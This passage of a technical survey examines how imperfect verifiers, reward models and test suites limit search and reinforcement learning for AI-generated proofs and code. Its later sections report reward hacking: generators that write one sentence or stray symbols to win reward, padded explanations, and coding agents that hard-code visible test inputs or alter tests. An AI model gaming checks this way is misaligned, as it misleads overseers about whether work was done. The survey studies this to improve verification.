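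Training raised the 7B model's success rate with a few attempts but lowered its coverage with many. The model had concentrated on some wrong answers that it judged to be right. To test this explanation, Song and colleagues replaced its verdicts with the true labels, and coverage no longer fell. With the 72B model as the judge, coverage fell again because the stronger judge still accepted some wrong answers. True labels do not always prevent this loss. A study by He and colleagues found that training on Lean's correct verdicts could also make a prover worse at long searches, because the training method favoured proofs that were already common.

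### A gap that comes from outside the model

A proof checker's verdicts, like the true labels in that experiment, do not depend on the model's ability. If a generator proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, filtering with a sound checker raises accuracy from 0.1% to 100%, a gap of 99.9 points. If the generator improves until half its attempts succeed, the gap shrinks to 50 points, but only because there are fewer wrong proofs to remove. Every accepted proof is still valid. When a model judges its own answers, the gap can close while many of the accepted answers are still wrong.

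Outside information, such as the correct answer, can also make a learned verifier much more accurate. Chandak and colleagues had models grade answers to hard competition problems and measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer. Open problems have no known answer to give the verifier, and most also lack any short answer to compare.

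A system without such help can try to keep its verifier ahead of its generator by using more compute to check answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this when it replaced human labels with many critiques of each proof, although its verifier had first learned from mathematicians' scores.

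## What more search does to a learned verifier's errors

A learned verifier will still accept some wrong answers, however much compute a system spends on checking. A false acceptance rate of 1% is excellent for a single attempt at an easy problem, but in a long search on a hard problem, most of the answers the verifier accepts can be wrong.

### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate, and f the false acceptance rate. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

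pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so 8.7% of the 1,094 accepted answers are correct. A system that submits the first accepted answer stops after about 91 attempts on average, usually with a wrong answer. A sound and complete verifier would let the system solve about 63% of such problems within 1,000 attempts and submit nothing on the rest.

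Extra samples soon stop helping. Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer after n samples when the system picks at random among the accepted ones. This chance is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate. In the example, the chance of submitting a correct answer is 0.9% after 10 samples, 5.8% after 100 and 8.7% after 1,000, where it stays. Over the same sample counts, coverage rises from 1.0% to 9.5% to 63%.

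The effect of difficulty is easier to see in odds. Before verification, the odds that a candidate is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 95 here. The multiplier may be the same for an easy problem and a hard one, but the hard problem starts from much worse odds:

| Chance that a candidate is right | Accepted answers that are correct | Average tries to first acceptance | False acceptance rate needed for 90% correct |
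|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 10 | 1 in 85 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 52 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 91 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 99 | 1 in 95,000 |

Between the last two rows, the problem becomes ten times harder but the average wait hardly changes, because nearly all of these searches end when the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Someone tracking only the wait would barely notice the added difficulty.

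A false acceptance rate of 1 in 9,500 is hard to measure, because showing with 95% confidence that a verifier is that good would require it to reject about 28,000 wrong answers in a row. The older judges that Iyengar tested on MATH-500 accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so their approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. A much better verifier can still fail on problems that its generator can rarely solve, as in Google DeepMind's run on 700 open Erdős problems, where 137 of 200 approved responses were fundamentally flawed.

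### Why the highest score can be a bad choice

Under best-of-n, a candidate can win because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Suppose one candidate in five is correct and the verifier scores each of these 8 out of 10. Most wrong candidates score 3, but one candidate in 1,000 contains a bad argument that the verifier scores 10. With one sample, the system is right 20% of the time. With 30 samples, it is right 97% of the time, because the sample almost certainly includes a correct candidate and probably doesn't include an overrated one. With 1,000 samples, accuracy falls to 37%, and with 10,000 the system is almost always wrong.

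In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can lose accuracy with more samples only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave. This curve plots t against f as the acceptance threshold moves from lenient to strict. Roughly, a curve that is not concave means that some high scores are less trustworthy than some lower ones, as the 10s are in the example.

Even when accuracy never falls, it usually levels off below 100%. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

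mp / (mp + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its strictest end, which is the value that t/f approaches as the threshold rises. A stricter threshold therefore helps only if it cuts wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. If m is 95 and the generator is right once in 1,000 attempts, the limit is 8.7% again. If m is 1,000, the limit is 50%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some threshold excludes every wrong answer while still admitting some right ones.

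Sampling until one candidate passes a strict threshold has the same limit. When the curve is concave, it is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, but any advantage disappears in very long searches.

Accuracy in short searches is a poor guide to accuracy in the limit of long ones, because the two depend on different parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the same early results are compatible with eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. In one of their experiments, several verifiers gave nearly identical results on a school word problem with up to three samples, then diverged with more. On the whole set of such problems, a verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion in short searches but fell behind in longer ones.

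Measuring the verifier's error rates directly predicts the results of more search better than fitting a curve to early results, at least when those rates are stable. Iyengar estimated the rates from 32 labelled samples per problem and forecast the results of searches with up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier, the forecasts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for the fitted curve. But the fitted curve was more accurate for a system that chose the highest-scored of up to 16 attempts at a software repair. The outcome then depends on the few candidates with extreme scores, and a small sample contains little information about them.

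Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also found a plateau. They measured how far a system falls short of the best one possible, given a limit on how far its outputs may depart from the generator's usual ones. As they relaxed the limit, the shortfall first grew, then could shrink somewhat if the verifier was accurate enough, and finally stayed constant. In their formulas the verifier's quality enters partly through t − f, known as Youden's index. That index alone can mislead. It is 0.94 for the verifier in the worked example and 0.95 for one with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 9,500, but about 8.7% of the answers the first accepts are correct, compared with about 90% for the second.

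A verifier that judges each step has more opportunities to go wrong. If it has a 98% chance of keeping the search on a good path at each of 50 steps, and its errors are independent, only about 36% of searches avoid every error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* finds that seemingly harmless errors of this kind can grow into complete failure with standard step-by-step methods. It investigates backtracking, which Botta and colleagues also used, as a remedy.

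### Best-of-n experiments

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used models from the GPT-3 family as both generators and verifiers, and trained the verifier only on whether each solution reached the right answer. For each problem, the system sampled many solutions and submitted the one the verifier ranked highest. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, much as in the example with the overrated candidate.

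Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the decline a mathematical form in 2022, in the experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judgement. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's usual ones, the real improvement from best-of-n closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each smaller reward model. The first term is the benefit of selection, and the second is the growing cost of the verifier's errors. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models delayed the decline without preventing it.

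Two years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, produced the Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples that Iyengar later reanalysed. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers tried three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the success rate of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. On formal problems, where Lean selected the answer, the success rate rose as fast as coverage.

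Brown and colleagues tested whether lucky guesses might explain the gap, since a verifier can hardly recognise a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning. They read the reasoning behind 105 answers that the benchmark marked correct on easier school word problems, and found it valid in 96 cases. Even on problems that the model rarely solved, most of the correct answers came with sound arguments that a better verifier might have recognised.

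All three experiments used models that are weak by current standards, so the points at which their curves peak or flatten don't apply to current models. The formula for accepted answers still applies, but p, t and f all change when the generator or the verifier changes.

Iyengar's reanalysis also shows why benchmark averages can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per sample on MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples each would give 96% coverage, but measured coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Long searches are mostly used for problems like these 44, where p is tiny and false acceptances do the most damage.

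### How training spreads a false acceptance

Dorner and colleagues also connect search with reinforcement learning. If a model trains on a pass-or-fail reward and the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, it ideally ends up behaving like the original sampled repeatedly until an answer passes. A verifier that limits search may therefore limit training in the same way. Actual training seldom reaches this ideal and can do worse, because each update makes some accepted outputs more common than others.

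The kind of error a verifier makes matters more in training than in search. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a search that submits one of them gives a wrong answer. In training, random acceptances reward a different mistake each time, so they don't consistently teach the model any one mistake. But a fixed blind spot rewards the same mistake whenever the model makes it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found this distinction in most of the results. Random errors mostly slow learning, roughly by the factor t − f. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

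Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study of arithmetic tasks in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model trained with this verifier solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. A similar flaw that worked only half the time had no such effect, because genuine attempts earned more reward. A model learns to exploit a flaw only if it can find the flaw and earns more reward by using it than by trying to solve the problem.

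In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse when accepted errors spread during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check supplies the reward. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every right answer. Training then always raises the total acceptance rate, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise too. If acceptance goes from 50% to 60% while that share goes from 10% to 30%, the reward rises but the rate of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%.

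Let g, h and r be the directions of change in the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, Moya and colleagues show that q grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − r) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to right answers. For example, training may encourage confident, well-organised writing, which could raise the probability of flawed proofs more than that of good ones. The term can also be negative, if learning the real task makes accepted errors less likely relative to right answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q. Once accepted errors are common, they contribute more of the reward and so more of the next update.

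The simplest case has one right answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a separate adjustable weight for each answer. Under plain gradient ascent, the more common of the two grows faster, even though both earn the same reward. An error that starts out rare may therefore do little harm, while one that starts out slightly more common than the right answer takes over.

It is impossible to tell from the training record alone which has happened. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical cases with the same verifier. All accepted answers are right in the first case and some are wrong in the second, but the model receives the same rewards and makes the same updates in both. No monitor that uses only the training record can therefore distinguish them, even with more verdicts from the same verifier. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as expert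 audits of some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the updates, which reversed a decline in correctness in an experiment with a language model. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for errors, and every audit of a research-level proof would take expert time.

### What happened when models trained against flawed verifiers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested open process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, under increasingly strong pressure. Rewording a solution without changing its logic barely affected the scores, but the verifiers responded less consistently to changes that did matter. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter verifier often lowered its score sharply, while Qwen's often kept the score high.

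The team then used each verifier's gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The smaller Skywork verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, was very vulnerable. Text optimized on one set of problems raised its average score for flawed solutions to another set from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork verifier's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.39 at most. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter verifier appeared to be robust, and its score fell from 0.29 to 0.25 under the longest attack.

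That robustness did not hold under reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small generator on problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the generator had learned to write a single introductory sentence and stop. Qwen's verifier checks for wrong steps, so it found none in a solution that made no mathematical claims. The earlier attack had tried to disguise flawed solutions, whereas this generator gave no solution at all.

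The Skywork run produced long, elaborate arguments. To see how much of the reward came from their style, the researchers reworded the trained generator's answers while keeping the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from the wording. The accuracy figures need some caution because the generator had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of these problems before training. Even training with a perfect verifier might have improved it little. The runs show that rewards can rise sharply without any gain in accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about how much a capable prover would deteriorate.

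Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, used a stronger generator and an easier verification task, which was to decide whether a final answer matched a known one. Hand-written rules rarely accept wrong answers but reject many right ones in unfamiliar formats, so the team had a language model review whatever the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters as the reviewer, the generator averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning, compared with 55.1% when trained with the rules alone. Part of that difference arose because rules also graded the benchmarks. When GPT-4o graded them instead, the scores were 60.4% and 58.4%.

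Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the reviewing model to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. Training looked normal for about 450 rounds. The reward then rose sharply while GPT-4o's independent assessment did not, and training eventually collapsed. The generator had learned to produce stray symbols and meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The original, less accurate model had not shown this problem.

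Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a verifier can be fooled, but more accurate verifiers are not necessarily easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tested ten models on wrong answers designed to deceive them. The main types of attack fooled two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, about 1% of the time or less. The larger of the two was also more accurate than the fine-tuned model. Some models that reasoned before judging accepted more than half of the deceptive answers of certain types. Writing a critique can help a verifier understand a difficult proof, but it also gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

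These experiments relied on answer keys or another model to estimate the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a task in which a program could calculate that reward exactly for every output. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The policies covered 124,416 possible situations, few enough for the program to find every minimal set of facts that justified each decision. An explanation scored well if it cited the facts that mattered and left out the rest.

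The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact reward and several flawed versions of it. The true reward started at 0.731 in every run. Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it would prefer the worse of two explanations:

| What the verifier rewarded | Selection error | Verifier's final reward | True final reward |
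|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0% | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Citing enough facts to justify the decision | 21% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the facts that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 13% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to pad its explanations because citing more facts was easy and always passed these verifiers. One explanation cited eight facts when only three had decided the matter. In the last row, nearly every answer earned the full reward almost immediately, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. This verifier ranked explanations no better than chance, but it did less harm than the two that the model could exploit.

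Random noise made learning less effective, and a language-model judge did no visible damage, apparently because it ranked explanations in nearly the right order. These runs show that a verifier's reward can keep rising while performance on the real task gets worse, but they are not direct evidence against learned judges, because the verifiers that did the most harm were hand-written rules. Padding also did harm in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, clearly in seven, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict. The task is much simpler than judging a proof.

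### When selection stays useful

Learned verifiers can still be useful for moderate searches on problems that the generator can often solve. Suppose one candidate in five is right and the verifier, as before, accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. With ten samples, the system submits a right answer 85.4% of the time. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer but still missed 5% of right ones, this would rise to 87.8%. Iyengar proves that the loss from false acceptances is at most n × f, so a search with few samples and a low false-acceptance rate behaves almost as if the verifier were sound.

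With only one candidate, a verifier can reduce the number of problems solved. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in one attempt. When the system submitted a fix only if a learned verifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the system discarded good fixes and had no second attempt. The best policy was to ignore the verifier with one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two, and use a stricter threshold from four onward. This calculation counts an unanswered problem as a failure. If a wrong answer is much worse than none, a strict threshold may be worthwhile even for a single attempt.

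A second verifier can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the original example, where the generator succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, used two verifiers with the same error rates and required both to accept an answer. If their errors are independent, together they accept 90% of right answers and 1 in 10,000 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 8.7% to 90%. But if the second verifier also accepts half the wrong answers that the first accepts, the share rises only to about 15%.

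Current judges seem closer to the second case. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts drawn at random from a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, the extra verdicts made almost no difference because many wrong answers fooled most of the judges. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, they added 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and 4.8 with 64. Stricter rules for combining verdicts, or a meta-verifier, can reduce errors further, but neither can catch a mistake that every judge overlooks.

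Some of a verifier's apparent decline against stronger generators is also easy to correct by resetting its acceptance threshold for each generator. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about the number expected by chance. Part of the problem was that the reward models gave the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong.

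Stopping training in time can preserve the benefits of an imperfect verifier. The generator that eventually fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier had earlier reached 58.1% on their benchmarks, almost as high as the run that never went wrong. But they needed an independent judge to see when the reward diverged from the real results, and nobody has the list of right answers needed to build such a judge for open problems.

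A learned verifier can also act as a filter, as Aletheia's did, and leave the final decision to a more reliable check. In the example with one right answer in 1,000, it reduces 1,000 candidates to about eleven, and each right answer has a 95% chance of being kept. A system that has to formalize each proof before Lean can check it would save nearly 99% of that work.

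## Test suites as the check on generated programs

Few programs come with a formal proof, so the final check on most generated code is a test suite. Researchers often group test suites with proof checkers because both give automatic verdicts that don't depend on a model's judgement. Brown and colleagues treated the two alike in their experiments on repeated sampling, including those on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source projects. An open DeepSeek model passed the tests for 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed for 56% of them. Counting these issues as solved assumes that every program that passes the tests is correct.

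A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and a test suite may try 20. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, wrote this function for a HumanEval task that asks for the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The function works for any list of whole numbers, and HumanEval's original tests for this task used only whole numbers. But the function calls `int`, which drops everything after the decimal point, so it returns 0, 3 for the list 0.5, 3.7. Another model's program for sorting number words passed its tests even though it deleted repeated words, turning "three one three" into "one three".

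### How often wrong programs pass

Both programs come from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They measured false passes on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, by checking the programs that passed the original tests against a much larger set of tests, as Iyengar did. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. A few of these failures are debatable, because some tasks don't specify what a program should do with an empty list.

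Models that were less accurate on a single try had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that HumanEval's original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's, because a weak model writes so few correct programs. Suppose that Vicuna is correct 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's false acceptance rates, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

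Drawing more samples can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its test-passing programs that are correct. If that share is 80% for a weak model, it will never match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first try. Stroebl and colleagues found weaker models whose maximum accuracy with repeated sampling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

Sampling can also do harm well before it reaches the ceiling if a false pass is worse than no answer. The researchers illustrated this with a simple calculation based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. They called 58% of the tasks easy, with an 87% chance of a right program on each attempt, and the rest hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first pass. These values give the following chances:

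| Attempt | System is still searching | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where false passes are more common. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the system shouldn't try at all.

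Experiments with actual programs gave a similar result. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied much more between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. These models are all weak by current standards, and the best limit for a newer model depends on how often it solves the tasks that remain after the first few attempts.

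### Right programs that fail

Stroebl and colleagues assumed that tests never reject a correct program. Brown and colleagues found that this assumption often fails on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. They ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one failed for 35 of the 122 problems with solutions in Python. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out, such as zero where the description specifies a positive number.

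"Large Language Monkeys" (Brown et al., 2024) also reports that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items, but some generated programs don't, so they pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. Repeated sampling makes such lucky passes more likely because each new program is another chance for one to occur.

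Careful construction does not remove these problems. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, audited the hidden checks in their own benchmark, where AI agents repair old scientific software or build engineering programs from specifications. They found 28 defects, of which 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

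Some of the defects surfaced when each case was solved with the method that the specification prescribed, which could not meet four of the tolerances. In another case, three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer, which used a scale factor missing from the specification. Agreement among models did not always indicate a faulty reference, since in one case four programs agreed on a different number and the reference was right.

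The wrongful passes were more serious. A circuit design passed under a 90% pass mark even though a formal check had found a counterexample. On a fluid-flow task, a 134-line program with no solver received full marks once the researchers had renamed one field in its output. The program evaluated formulas from the specification and always reported an error of zero, which the task's check accepted without recalculating. The three strongest models had written real solvers for this task, but their scores could not distinguish those solvers from a program without one.

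People usually investigate an unexpected failure more closely than a pass, so an audit of this kind probably misses more wrongful passes than wrongful rejections. The ratio of 24 to two therefore does not mean that wrongful passes are rare.

### Letting a model write the tests

New code often has no tests, so many systems have a language model write them. A test needs an expected output as well as an input, and working out that output can be as hard as solving the problem in competitive programming. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, avoid this difficulty by generating only inputs. They trained a language model to examine two candidate programs, run them, and write a generator for inputs on which their outputs differ. The model received a reward of 1 for a valid input that produced different outputs, 0 for a valid input that didn't, and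 −1 for an invalid input.

The system then runs all the candidates on up to 512 of these inputs. For each input, every candidate in the largest group with the same output gets a vote, and the system submits the candidate with the most votes. With 64 candidates per problem from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the selected program was correct this often:

| Selection method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
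|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Learned reward model | 61.9% | 68.0% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| Generated tests with expected outputs (CodeRM) | 68.4% | 71.4% | 31.3% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Vote on inputs chosen to separate candidates | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

Running the programs was much more useful than scoring them with the reward model, which did worse than random choice on three of the five benchmarks. That model had only 8 billion parameters and scored programs without running them, so a stronger judge might do better. Choosing the inputs carefully added 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points over random inputs.

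The same method can reveal false passes in a benchmark. In one problem, a program must find the highest total score from repeatedly removing adjacent pairs of numbers, where each pair scores the difference between its two numbers. Two programs had passed all the benchmark's tests. On a list of seven numbers that the verifier generated, the first returned 159 and the second returned 167. The second program did not require the numbers in a pair to be adjacent.

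A vote can still choose the wrong program if most candidates share a mistake. Tests with expected outputs have a similar weakness when the test writer shares the generator's mistake, as can happen when both work from the same misleading description. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks, for example that a list was sorted, but left the hidden tests unchanged. A generator wrote 64 programs for each task, and the system chose among them using tests that a model wrote from the same description.

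With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the extended version of HumanEval, the false statements reduced selected accuracy from 85.8% to 72.0%. Coverage fell from 90.5% to 84.0%, accounting for 6.5 points of the loss. The other 7.3 points came from poorer selection, because the tests more often led to the selection of a wrong program when a right one was available. In one task, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even, and none of the generated tests included a list that broke this pattern. The share of tests with inputs that contradicted the false statement fell by 18.9 points.

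In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, adding more tests from the same source raised selected accuracy only from 77.0% to 78.0%. A separate robustness check, designed not to rely on the false statement, raised it to 81.8%, and more of these checks raised it to 82.4%. The researchers planted the false statements, and all the models were small or fairly old, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

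### Combining tests with a learned judge

A learned judge can read the code itself and may notice mistakes that no test happens to trigger. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared tests, a judge and a combination of the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for faulty tests. An open model with 32 billion parameters made 26 attempts at each issue:

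| Selection method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Learned judge | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Tests and judge together | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 64.4% |

The tests and the judge each closed about 30% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, while the combination closed 55%.

The tests included the project's existing ones and new ones written by a trained model. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best correct fixes from the best incorrect ones. Many of the others did not reproduce the bug or contained bugs of their own. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect fix and failed a correct one.

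The judge read both the final code and the agent's record of its work, and relied heavily on the record. A judge trained on the code alone selected a correct fix for only 37.6% of the issues. But the record could also be misleading. In one case, the judge approved a wrong fix while giving most attention to passages where the agent claimed that the fix worked and handled unusual cases.

The combined method keeps only the judge's highest-ranked fixes, then picks the one that passes the most tests, using the judge's score to break ties. Starting with the judge's ranking limits the damage from bad tests, and without this step the result fell from 51.0% to 49.8%. Using the judge with only the project's existing tests gave 47.4%, so the generated tests helped despite their faults. Stronger models have since made the absolute scores out of date, but the comparison is good evidence that tests and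 judges can correct some of each other's mistakes.

### Passing fixes that maintainers would reject

In that comparison, a fix counts as right if it passes SWE-bench's own tests. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, are often harder to satisfy. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests. For the study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them.

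The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the approval rates for AI fixes by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the share of issues with an acceptable fix was still 24 percentage points lower than the share with a fix that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes merely had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The opposite error, in which a valid fix fails the tests, was less common and occurred for only one of 27 issues in a small check.

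The results show that a benchmark's pass rate can greatly overstate the share of fixes that a project would accept. They do not establish how often maintainers would reject current models' work, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not respond to the reviews, as a human programmer normally could.

Harder benchmarks have had similar problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by experienced engineers found 249. Some tests required details missing from the task description, while others let incomplete solutions pass. If 30% is right, even a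 model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

### Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the task

A coding agent that can see the tests, run them and revise its program has many opportunities to exploit their gaps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including changing the tests or their expected outputs and writing code that works only on the visible examples.

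*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate an agent's success. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in a single query. The specification required such combinations to work, so a program that fully met it would pass both sets of tests.

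The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search method. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table containing the visible tests' inputs instead of a compiler.

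Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. An agent can fix one failing test at a time without building the shared structure that the features need to work together. Search methods that keep the program with the best visible score may also preserve these piecemeal fixes. Of the three methods that Zhao and colleagues tried, one of this kind produced the largest gap for OpenAI's agent Codex.

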